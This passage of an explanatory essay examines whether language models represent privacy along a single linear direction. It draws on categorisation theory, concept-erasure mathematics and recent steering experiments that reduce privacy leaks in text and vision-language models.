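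Medin and Schaffer were interested in learning tasks where associating a single component with reward doesn't help. In one, the learner must go right if the stimuli are white and left if they are black, so white, black, left and right each lead to a reward half the time. In their theory, the best-known early exemplar theory, people store particular cases instead of a summary and judge a new case by the old cases it resembles. The overall similarity of two cases is the *product* of their similarities on each feature, so one important difference can outweigh many likenesses, as it does when people tell a mannequin from a human being.

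Suppose someone who remembers all four flows from the table is asked about sending a diagnosis to an employer, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The flow's similarity to the remembered violations is 1 (the same flow) plus 0.09 (salary to doctor, which differs in both respects), or 1.09. Its similarity to the permitted flows is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because each differs in one respect. The theory therefore predicts the answer "violation" with probability 1.09/1.69, or about 64%. Any multiplier s between 0 and 1 makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one, because 1 + s² is greater than 2s. The average-distance rule gives a tie, because the average is one mismatch for both the violations and the permitted flows.

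In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary continuously, such as size or angle. In his version, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and people can attend to some dimensions more than others. Like the original, it allows curved boundaries around groups of remembered cases, so it doesn't predict a single direction over the input features.

### Do people find linearly separable categories easier?

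If people classified things by weighted sums, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, describe the fourth experiment in detail. It used photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. Sixteen people learned categories that followed a two-out-of-three rule, with the same structure as the camera and clinic example. Another sixteen learned categories that no weighted sum can separate:

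| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | 110, 101, 011 | 100, 010, 001 |
| Not linearly separable | 001, 011, 100 | 010, 101, 110 |

Here each digit stands for one feature. In the lower row, 011 and 100 together contain the same features as 010 and 101, so the argument about diagnoses and salaries applies again. Average similarity within and between categories was the same for both pairs of categories, which ruled out the explanation that one pair was better organised.

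The two groups made about the same number of errors, but this was weak evidence. Only 11 of the 32 people ever got two rounds in a row fully right. Those with the non-separable categories were correct 65% of the time, and they could have reached 66% by using only one feature. They may have been using a linear rule that got some items wrong.

Levering and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 270 students, geometric shapes and longer training. The *non-separable* categories were easier, with 80.6% correct during training against 74.5% for the separable ones. In the final test, only 3 of 126 learners put both exceptions in the wrong category, as they would have if they had followed a prototype rule.

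Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, offer a simple explanation for that advantage. The non-separable categories had a shorter rule when written with "and" and "or" (five terms against eight), so people who looked for verbal rules had a shorter one to find. Rosedahl and Ashby then tested 120 students on striped discs whose categories depended on bar width and angle together, which is hard to put into words. They matched straight and curved boundaries for expected difficulty and found that separability made no difference.

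The evidence is mixed. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) objects that earlier studies used small, poorly differentiated categories, and it reports signs that linear separability constrains learning more when categories are larger and more distinct. Privacy has far more than six examples, so this objection may well apply to it. But people can clearly learn categories that no weighted sum of the obvious features separates. Language models learn from human-written text, so we shouldn't expect the concepts in that text to be linearly separable in such features.

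### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is the most explicitly geometric of these theories. It represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or weight. *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces* (Gärdenfors and Holmqvist, 1994) proposes that a natural category is a *convex* region, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them. For example, if water at 36 and at 40 degrees is comfortable for a bath, so is water at 38. The paper also shows that prototypes produce such regions, because assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into convex cells with straight boundaries.

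Convexity is a weaker requirement than linear separability. Comfortable bathwater temperatures form a convex range, but no single threshold separates them from all other temperatures, because some are too cold and others too hot. Temperature alone is still enough to identify comfortable bathwater, but we need two thresholds. In two dimensions, it takes at least three straight boundaries to enclose a region.

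Whether one direction is enough can depend on the contrast class. Comfortable and scalding water temperatures are both convex regions, and one threshold separates them. A flat boundary fits between any two convex regions that don't overlap. If privacy violations and general medical questions formed two such regions, one direction could therefore separate them perfectly. The same direction might fail against harmless requests in general, which could surround the violations, and a researcher who tested only the medical contrast would miss this failure.

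If we code information type and recipient as 0 or 1 in the diagnosis and salary example, the four flows are the corners of a square, with the violations at opposite corners. The point halfway between the two violations is also halfway between the two permitted flows, so the two categories can't both be convex without overlapping. A defender of conceptual spaces could answer that these are the wrong dimensions. On a dimension such as "how much this recipient needs this information", the permitted flows would be at one end and the violations at the other. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist note that learning new concepts often involves adding new dimensions, and a neural network can do something similar.

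### How a network can build the missing dimension

Let x be 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for a salary, and let y be 1 for a doctor and 0 for an employer. One layer of a network can compute m = max(0, x + y − 1), a weighted sum with negative values replaced by zero. The new entry m is 1 only when a diagnosis goes to a doctor.

| Flow | x | y | m | x + y − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis to doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
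| Diagnosis to employer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salary to doctor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Salary to employer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation now has three entries, and a probe with weights (1, 1, −2) separates the flows perfectly. A later layer can multiply this score by some vector v and add the result to the activation, so that a single direction represents whether a flow is a violation. In an earlier layer that holds only x and y, the same probe method would find no direction that separates the flows, and a researcher who tested only that layer would wrongly conclude that the model had no linear representation of the violation.

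Exemplar theory also fits this pattern. ALCOVE, which Levering and colleagues tested, is a network version of the theory. One layer computes the similarity of a new case to each stored case, and the next takes a weighted sum of those similarities. The rule is linear in the similarities but nonlinear in the original features. A model could handle hundreds of exceptions to a privacy norm this way and still represent all its verdicts along the same direction v.

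Whether a real model does this depends on what its training rewarded. It may have learned that a patient's diagnosis can be shared with doctors without learning the same about ambulance crews. It may also represent judgments about surveillance separately from judgments about disclosure if the two call for different responses, such as warning the user in one case and withholding a fact in the other.

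The legal debate therefore can't settle how many directions a model needs. A model could combine the sixteen harms into one verdict even if Solove is right that they have no common core. It might also represent the sender, the recipient and the type of information without ever combining them into a verdict, even if Nissenbaum is right that every improper flow breaches a norm.

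## What one direction can and cannot do in linear algebra

We can answer some questions about a privacy direction with arithmetic alone. Difference vectors, averages of directions and sums of pushes follow a few simple rules, whatever a model has learned about surveillance or disclosure. Experimental results are easy to misread if you don't know these rules.

### Every yes/no label has a difference vector

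Any set of examples sorted into "yes" and "no" gives one difference vector between the two groups. This is as true of the label "violates privacy or contains a recipe" as it is of "violates privacy", so the existence of a difference vector is not evidence that a concept is unified.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, split the total spread of such a dataset into its parts:

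R = pR₊ + qR₋ + pq δδᵀ.

Here p and q are the shares of "yes" and "no" examples, R₊ and R₋ are the spreads within each group, and δ is the difference vector. The last term comes from the separation between the groups and lies along a single line, however mixed the concept is. The differences between a hidden camera and a leaked diagnosis, both "yes" examples, are in R₊, so a researcher who keeps only δ loses them.

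One vector is enough in the sense of the erasure theorem from *LEACE*, which states that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. A linear classifier with weights w and bias b gives a class with mean m an average score of w · m + b, so if the classes share a mean, they get the same average score whatever the weights. Individual scores still vary around that average, but the theorem covers convex losses, for which this variation either raises the average loss or leaves it unchanged. Setting the weights to zero, which gives every case the same score, therefore does at least as well. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference improves on the constant guess.

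The theorem also gives the number of dimensions to erase. If a label has k classes, the k class means, measured from the overall mean and weighted by class size, add up to zero. Any k − 1 of them therefore determine the last, so together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing a yes/no label means removing one dimension. A label with one class for "harmless" and one for each of Solove's sixteen harms has seventeen classes, so erasing it means removing at most sixteen.

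Belrose and colleagues tested this on parts of speech in BERT, an early Google language model. With 18 tags ("noun", "verb" and so on), their method removed 17 dimensions. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and removes the probe's directions. It removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. So the number of directions an iterative method removes is a poor estimate of how many parts a concept has.

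A single erased direction can leave a lot behind. Suppose surveillance and disclosure violations are equally common and have these averages:

| Cases | Mean activation | After erasing along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance violations | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosure violations | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| All violations | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless cases | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After erasure, violations and harmless cases have the same mean, so no linear classifier can predict "violates privacy" better than a constant guess. But surveillance violations are still at (1, −1), well away from the harmless cases, so a probe trained on surveillance alone would detect them. To hide both facets, the researcher has to erase both dimensions.

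*Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports a case of this with chest X-rays. The researchers erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube from an image model's activations, and a linear probe on the same data fell to an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An attacker who knew whether each patient had a collapsed lung could still detect the tube within those two groups, with an AUROC of 0.771, or 0.606 using a linear classifier. Part of the linear figure came from estimation error. When the researchers fitted the eraser to the test data, a linear classifier reached only 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other. The rest arises because the theorem guarantees only that the overall means are equal, not the means within each group.

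Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used those representations to predict people's professions. The gap between the rates at which the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158.

The theorem also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports that linear probes recovered an erased attribute from new photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. A language model is nonlinear, so it may still use an erased concept that no linear probe can find.

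### One average for many facets

Researchers who want a single privacy vector usually pool examples of several harms, which in effect averages the facets' difference vectors. How well the average represents each facet depends on how closely those vectors align.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be unit vectors for n facets, and suppose every pair has the same cosine similarity c. Their average is a = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. The projection of any facet onto a is

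uᵢ · a = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n = c + (1 − c)/n.

The squared length of a is the average of these n projections, so it has the same value. Dividing the projection by the length of a gives the cosine:

cos(uᵢ, a) = √(c + (1 − c)/n).

| Cosine between facets | 2 facets | 4 facets | 16 facets | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

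No other single direction has a higher cosine with its least-aligned facet. For any unit vector w, the average of its cosines with the facets is w · a, where a is the average of the facets' unit vectors. The value of w · a can't exceed the length of a, and the smallest cosine can't exceed the average cosine.

For steering, the table gives the share of a push along the average that lies along a facet's own direction. With sixteen perpendicular facets, a researcher has to push four times as far along the average to move a facet as much as a push along its own direction would, and the side effects grow with the length of the push.

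A shared direction can detect violations well if the signal is strong enough, even when it is a poor steering vector for every facet. Suppose a violation moves the activation four units along its own facet's direction, and noise has a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. The facet's own direction then separates these violations from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.998. The average of sixteen facet directions gives 0.98 if each pair has a cosine of 0.5, 0.94 if the cosine is 0.26, and 0.76 if the directions are perpendicular. If the violation moves the activation twelve units, the average gives 0.98 even when the directions are perpendicular.

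All this assumes that each facet contributes equally. If facet i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples, its cosine with the average becomes

(c + (1 − c)pᵢ) / √(c + (1 − c)(p₁² + … + pₙ²)).

Suppose 70% of the violations in a dataset are disclosures and the other fifteen harms make up 2% each.

| Cosine between facets | Equal shares | Disclosure (70%) | Each rare facet (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
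| 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The "privacy" direction is now almost exactly the disclosure direction. A test set with the same proportions would hide the problem, because seven in ten of its cases would be disclosures too. Averaging the facets with equal weight removes the effect of frequency.

Length can cause the same problem, since a facet with a longer difference vector counts for more in the average. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) addresses this by scaling each pair's difference to length one before summing. It justifies the sum by assuming that the differences scatter around a single mean direction. If they instead form sixteen clusters, the sum still gives a direction but doesn't show that the assumption has failed.

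*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks how well the individual differences agree with the resulting steering vector by taking the mean cosine between each pair's difference and that vector. When there are many differences of equal length, this mean is the square root of their average pairwise cosine, as in the table's last column. A mean of 0.5 therefore implies that two randomly chosen differences have a cosine of only about 0.25 on average. Such disagreement could come from distinct facets or from a lot of noise in each pair, and the mean cosine can't be used to distinguish between them.

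### The contrast class changes the cosines

The formula treats the cosine between facets as given, but that cosine depends partly on what researchers choose to contrast the facets with. Suppose three kinds of violation have the mean activations (t, 1, 0, 0), (t, 0, 1, 0) and (t, 0, 0, 1). All violations share the first entry, and each of the other entries belongs to one facet.

If harmless cases are at (0, 0, 0, 0), each facet's difference vector is its mean, and any two of these vectors have a cosine of t²/(t² + 1). The cosine is 0 when t is 0, 0.5 when t is 1 (the shared component is then as large as the facet's own part), and 0.9 when t is 3.

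If each facet is instead contrasted with the average of the other two, the shared component t cancels and the first difference vector becomes (0, 1, −½, −½). Every pair of difference vectors then has a cosine of −0.5, however large t was. For n facets arranged like these, the cosine is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.07 for sixteen. The difference vectors add up to zero, so they have no average direction. A researcher who trains directions to distinguish facets such as surveillance and disclosure from each other, and finds that the directions don't align, has therefore learned nothing about whether the model also represents "violation".

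A large common term doesn't necessarily mean that the direction represents the norm, either. The first entry might represent the model's verdict on each case or something trivial, such as the mention of a named person, and the arithmetic would be the same. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes an extreme case where the common term has nothing to do with the examples. Language model activations tend to be offset from zero in a consistent direction, so the raw averages of two unrelated sets of texts can point in much the same direction until one subtracts the offset.

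In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the training examples for ten concepts so that about 90% came from one group of topics, then computed steering vectors from them. Measured from the mean of all the classes, the vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and their score on a steering benchmark dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. They then kept only directions along which the target concept varied more than the other classes did. This reduced the cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543.

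This works well when the classes are unrelated concepts, because whatever they share is probably a nuisance. It could do harm if the classes were sixteen kinds of privacy violation with no harmless cases among them, because subtracting their shared mean from each one would remove what marks them all as violations, along with any nuisance. For privacy, it is safer to give each facet its own harmless cases, matched for topic and wording. For example, the hidden camera could be matched with a camera in a bank vault, and the leaked diagnosis with one passed on with consent. Anything the difference vectors still share is then a better candidate for the norm.

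The directions for different facets can also align simply because people write about those facets together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When compression was tight, or when training favoured small weights, words that often occurred together got overlapping directions, so that "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Surveillance and disclosure often appear in the same news stories, and their directions might overlap for that reason alone. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so this is only a possible explanation to rule out.

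### When several vectors are better than one

If one average serves the facets badly, an obvious remedy is to compute a vector for each and add them all. But addition gives

h + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ = h + v, where v = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ.

Adding sixteen vectors with fixed weights at one layer is the same as adding a single vector v, their weighted sum. Every activation moves by v, so their positions relative to one another don't change. Later layers may respond differently to a camera request and a diagnosis request, but they may also do so when only one vector is added.

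The sum can also be hard to control. *ORBIT* (2026), which concerns tones of voice, reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" at one layer and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If all four vectors had length one, the first pair's sum would have length 1.05 and the second's 1.71, so the same settings would give a much weaker push with the first pair.

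Several vectors do more than one if their weights depend on the input. A system could add a surveillance vector or a disclosure vector only when an activation scores high for that concept. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the simplest building block for this. A steering vector adds the same b to every activation, whereas the smallest kind of weight update adds (a · z)b, so the amount of b depends on the layer's input z. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use filters called conceptors, which keep several directions at different strengths and scale what is already present in the activation. Text steered with conceptors expressed the target concept more often than text steered with three methods based on averages.

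Separate vectors also let someone adjust the strength of each one independently. A hospital may need a strong push against disclosure but a weak one against interrogation, because doctors have to ask personal questions. Each combination still adds up to a single vector, but the hospital can choose combinations that it couldn't reach by scaling one privacy vector.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the vectors work well together. The identity holds only within one layer, and *SYNC* (2026) cites earlier work in which injecting each vector at a different layer worked better than merging them, because the vectors interfered with one another less. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), however, applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method, one trait often dominated the other, and spreading the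 vectors over different layers seemed to make the text less coherent.

When reading activations, a weighted sum of sixteen scores is likewise a single score along one combined direction. Sixteen separate directions therefore help only if their scores are combined in some other way, such as flagging a request when *any* score is high. Suppose again that there are sixteen perpendicular facets, and that a violation raises the score on one of them by four units, with noise of standard deviation one. Flagging every request that scores above 3 on at least one facet catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. A single threshold on the average direction, set to wrongly flag the same 2%, catches 15% of violations.

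Erasure also works better with several directions, as the surveillance and disclosure example showed. It can greatly affect a model's behaviour. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69.

### Separate directions or a curved structure

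A model might need more than one direction to represent privacy and still represent it linearly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of features whose values consist of several numbers. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into simpler features that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent for places mentioned in a text. Dog breeds are an example of features that are never active together, since a text that calls an animal a poodle doesn't also call it a beagle.

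Real features rarely meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how reducible features are. They grouped similar dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century were all among the top 28. To find out whether models use such circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They found few other interpretable features of this kind, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

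There are therefore three hypotheses about how a model might represent privacy, and they differ in what lies between two facets.

| Hypothesis | Facets' difference vectors | Halfway between two facets |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | nearly parallel | an ordinary violation |
| Several separable directions | distinct, and readable one at a time | both facets at half strength |
| A curved or irreducible structure | turn gradually along a curve | possibly a third facet |

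Days of the week illustrate the last row. They lie on a circle, and the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is nearer the centre but at Tuesday's angle. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day, so this midpoint should represent Tuesday. By contrast, a mixture of surveillance and disclosure that represented blackmail would be surprising.

Several separable directions are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, even in its strong form. If surveillance, disclosure and the rest are distinct features with a direction each, then every feature is still a direction, and "privacy" is the name of the group. Solove's view of privacy and the hypothesis could therefore both be right. The directions don't have to be perpendicular either. Suppose surveillance is (1, 0) and disclosure is (0.5, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.5. A probe with weights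 (1, −0.58) gives surveillance a score of 1 and disclosure a score of about 0. This is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues that a probe only has to be perpendicular to the *other* features.

A curved structure conflicts with the strong form, though Engels and colleagues still call such features "linear" in a looser sense, because a circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. Curvature can also arise without any special mechanism. Prieto and colleagues got a circle of months using only records of which months appeared in the same passages.

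Privacy could also fall between the first two hypotheses, with a shared component and a separate part for each facet. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured something close to this for depression, using sentences about fourteen symptoms. They fitted a subspace of twenty directions, leaving out one symptom, and measured the share of that symptom's difference vector, by squared length, that lay inside the subspace. The share was 92% in Qwen 2.5 3B, 70% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in OLMo 3 7B. The same facets may therefore have a lot in common in one model and little in another. The researchers warn, however, that some of the twenty directions may reflect topic or wording.

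One direction can be enough to answer a yes/no question even when the representation is curved. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle of days, so a straight cut can separate them from the other five, and one direction is enough to detect the weekend. One direction is not enough to pick out Monday and Thursday together, because any straight cut with both on one side also includes either Tuesday and Wednesday or Friday through Sunday. If a model arranged information flows along a curve, one direction would be enough to detect privacy violations as long as the violations lay next to one another.

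## Experiments that steer privacy with one vector

Several research groups have computed a single privacy vector and found that adding it to a language model's activations made the model more careful. One group built its vector from examples of all sixteen harms in Solove's taxonomy, so its results seem like a natural test of whether one direction can represent all sixteen.

### One vector for sixteen harms

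Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy*, collected three to six cases of each harm and had GPT-4o write thousands more like them. They dropped near-duplicates, then had GPT-4o label each remaining text as a violation or not. This left 4,789 texts about privacy, 3,771 of which describe violations. The violations include a hospital employee posting a patient's condition on social media, and the other texts include parents listening to their child through a baby monitor. Four people also labelled 100 random texts, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

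The harmless texts are well chosen because they are also about privacy. If they had been recipes and football reports, the difference vector would mostly have reflected whether a text is about privacy at all. But harmless surveillance is much easier to imagine than harmless blackmail. If most of the harmless texts cover a few topics such as surveillance, the difference vector will partly reflect the kind of privacy matter as well as whether it is a violation. Linear probes separated violations from harmless texts with accuracies between roughly 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the model and layer, but we can't tell how much of that came from wording. A probe could rely on phrases such as "without permission", which GPT-4o probably used far more often when describing violations.

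The researchers computed a steering vector from 500 violations and 500 harmless texts by subtracting the mean activation of the violations from the mean activation of the harmless texts. They added a multiple of this vector at one layer each time the model generated a token, and searched for the best multiple for each model and layer. The paper describes no separate validation set for this search, so some of the gains may come from picking the best of many settings.

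The experiments tested 12 models in three ways. In the first test, the model judged whether unseen texts from the dataset described violations. The second, SALAD-Privacy, measured how often the model answered privacy-related questions safely. The third, ConfAIde, had the model rate how acceptable various flows of information are, with lower scores for stricter answers. People average −62 on its first set of questions (2a) and −40 on its second (2b). The table shows results for six of the models before and after steering.

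| Model | Judging accuracy | SALAD-Privacy safety rate | ConfAIde 2a | ConfAIde 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 68 → 12 | 96 → −8 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.75 | −86 → −8 | −16 → −1 |
| Llama-3-8b-it | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.33 → 0.58 | −79 → −67 | −96 → −85 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 1 → 1 | 81 → 86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.85 → 0.77 | 17 → 8 | 22 → 15 |
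| Qwen-2.5-14b | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.85 | −15 → −53 | −95 → −35 |

Judging improved in 11 of the 12 models. The SALAD-Privacy safety rate rose in eight, fell in three and stayed the same in one. On ConfAIde, answers became stricter in 14 of 24 comparisons and moved closer to the human average in 16. These counts differ because some models started out stricter than people. Llama-3-8b-it, for example, became more lenient, which brought its answers closer to people's but counts as a loss if stricter is always better. One baseline differs between two of the paper's tables, which could change each ConfAIde count by one.

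Llama-2-13b-chat made the largest gain of any model in judging violations, but it also gave fewer safe answers and became more lenient on both sets of ConfAIde questions. The vector therefore does not strengthen every kind of privacy-respecting behaviour in this model.

Some of the improvement in the judging scores may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. An accuracy of 0.51 is about what a model gets by giving the same answer to every text, and steering moves every activation by the same amount. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on 1,000 of the texts raised its accuracy to 0.85. When the researchers computed a vector from the fine-tuned model and added it to the original, accuracy reached only 0.57. The model could evidently learn the distinction, but adding a constant vector produced little of the improvement that fine-tuning did.

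Steering barely changed Llama-3-8b-it's ability to predict ordinary text, but it made Mistral-7b worse at this, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.2 to 6.6. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of steering's effect is specific to privacy.

The paper reports no results for individual harms, which is its most serious gap on the question of whether one direction can represent privacy. Qwen-2.5-7b's gain of eight points in judging could be eight points for every harm, or sixteen points for half of them and nothing for the rest, so the study can't show whether the vector works for all sixteen. Separate results for each harm might not have settled this either. After the researchers set aside 500 harmless texts to compute the vector, 518 remained for testing, enough for a balanced test of about 65 cases per harm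 if they were evenly spread. An accuracy measured on 65 cases has a standard error of about six points, which is larger than most of the gains.

### Uneven protection within a narrower concept

In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2026) do give a breakdown, though for a much narrower concept. They wanted vision-language models to refuse requests for personal identifiers, such as the phone number on an ID card. They paired texts that contained identifiers with texts that didn't, and applied PCA to the differences in the models' activations between the two. They then edited the weights of three models to push activations along the resulting direction. Before the change, the models refused less than 2% of requests for identifiers. Afterwards they refused 93.3% on average, and refused at most 1.3% of questions in a test with unrelated images.

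| Model | Addresses refused | Emails refused | Phone numbers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 87% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 79% | 80% |
| Vicuna-13B | 97% | 80% | 88% |

A single direction protected some types of contact details better than others, even though contact details have far more in common with each other than surveillance has with blackmail. The researchers suggest that the models may treat home addresses as more sensitive, or that the mix of examples used to find the direction may be responsible. The second explanation would be a mild case of a common facet dominating an average.

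The same experiment also gives evidence for a shared component. The models refused more than 90% of requests about real scanned documents, including requests for identifier types that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction, such as credit card numbers. So something in the direction must generalise beyond the original examples.

However, the contrast class was text without identifiers, so the direction separates text that contains personal details from text that doesn't. In Nissenbaum's terms, it represents the type of information but not the recipient or the transmission principle. A model steered this way would probably also refuse to read people the address on their own form.

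### Vectors built from the model's own leaks

*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model is about to commit a privacy violation, rather than whether a text describes one. It studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may mention a diagnosis several times in its reasoning, where someone could read it, and then decline to reveal it in its answer.

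The researchers used AirGapAgent-R, a dataset of scenarios in which an assistant holds simulated user data, some of it inappropriate to share in the situation. They recorded the activation at the last input token, before the model had written anything, and grouped the cases by whether the model's reasoning later leaked data. They then subtracted one group's mean activation from the other's to get a single vector. They applied this vector once, at the last layer and the last input token, with a strength chosen on separate validation cases. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded 2,912 test cases for leaks and for how useful the final answers were.

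| Model | Share of reasoning traces that leak | Usefulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.727 → 0.595 | 0.812 → 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.385 → 0.316 | 0.758 → 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.077 → 0.053 | 0.106 → 0.109 |

With this many cases, the reductions are too large to be sampling noise. They are still modest, since QwQ-32B kept leaking in about six out of ten traces. The smallest model's result is hard to interpret because a model that almost never gives a useful answer has few chances to leak anything. Llama leaked 18% less but also lost about 6% of its usefulness, so the vector affected more than privacy.

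The last layer may not have been the best place to steer. Batra and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activity differed strongly between leaking and non-leaking cases. In Llama, which has 32 layers, these neurons were most common around layers 18–22, and in all three models they became rarer again towards the last layer. They didn't test adding the vector at an earlier layer.

Sorting cases by outcome guarantees that the vector is related to behaviour, but the relation may have little to do with the norm. Cases where the model leaks may be longer or harder, or may contain more private facts. *The Model's Tell* (2026) sorts cases in the same way, and for this reason calls the result only a "leakage-related direction". *SALT* also covers only cases of disclosure, so its vector provides no evidence about surveillance or distortion.

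Different ways of protecting even one kind of information can need different vectors. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe photographs of people and often mention their age, race, gender, weight or eye colour. They computed one vector from the difference between descriptions that leave out such traits and descriptions that include them, and another from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to direct questions such as "What is this person's race?" The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in all three models they examined.

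Each vector worked fairly well alone. On the model LLaVA-1.5, the first cut mentions of the traits by 80%, and the second made the model refuse 70% of direct questions. With both vectors, mentions fell by only 45% and the refusal rate was 20%. Accuracy on unrelated questions about images dropped to 25%, from 50% with the first vector alone and 59% with the second. Xing and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two directions. The directions are perpendicular, so a push along one leaves the projection on the other unchanged, and the two can't simply cancel. But the combined push is longer than either alone, and the drop in general accuracy suggests that it disrupted the model more broadly.

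The researchers got better results by making small changes to the pixels of the photograph itself, which moved the activations towards both vectors. Mentions then fell by 48%, the refusal rate was 53% and general accuracy was 44%. The results were better possibly because the researchers targeted the first vector across the whole input and the second only at its last token, so the two changes interfered less with each other.

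The two nearly perpendicular vectors correspond to two behaviours, leaving something out and refusing to answer. They show that a direction for one privacy-protecting behaviour can be almost useless for another, but they are not evidence that privacy itself has two facets, because the private facts are the same for both behaviours.

### One direction to read, a different push for each case

Under contextual integrity, a privacy norm can require silence in one context and permit a full answer in another, so a vector that always favours silence will correct some mistakes and cause others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, measured both kinds of mistake. They used 1,198 photographs that people had labelled with how precisely a model should state the location. For a famous landmark, the model may give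 the exact place. For a private home, it should not name even the country. The middle level allows a country or city.

A single direction was useful for reading the right level from the models' activations. In four models, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer predicted the right level with 54–59% accuracy, while the models' own answers matched it only 28–47% of the time. The three levels also lay roughly in order. The steps from the strictest level to the middle one and from the middle one to the most permissive pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.55 and 0.93 at the best layer.

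To steer the model toward disclosing less, they first added one fixed vector to every input. They then tried a system that uses the activation's score along a single axis to determine which vector to add, if any. It adds one vector if the score indicates that the photograph calls for less detail, a different vector if it indicates that the photograph permits more, and no vector if the score falls in between.

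| Model | Reveals too much: unsteered / fixed / chosen | Reveals too little: unsteered / fixed / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23% / 19% / 17% | 37% / 38% / 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% / 35% / 31% | 9% / 15% / 11% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 41% / 25% / 28% | 21% / 31% / 18% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 26% / 19% / 19% | 41% / 43% / 27% |

The fixed vector reduced over-disclosure in all four models but increased under-disclosure. With 243 test photographs, increases of one or two points could be noise, but those for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama are larger. Overall accuracy still rose by 3–6 points, compared with 11–21 points for the system that chose how to steer.

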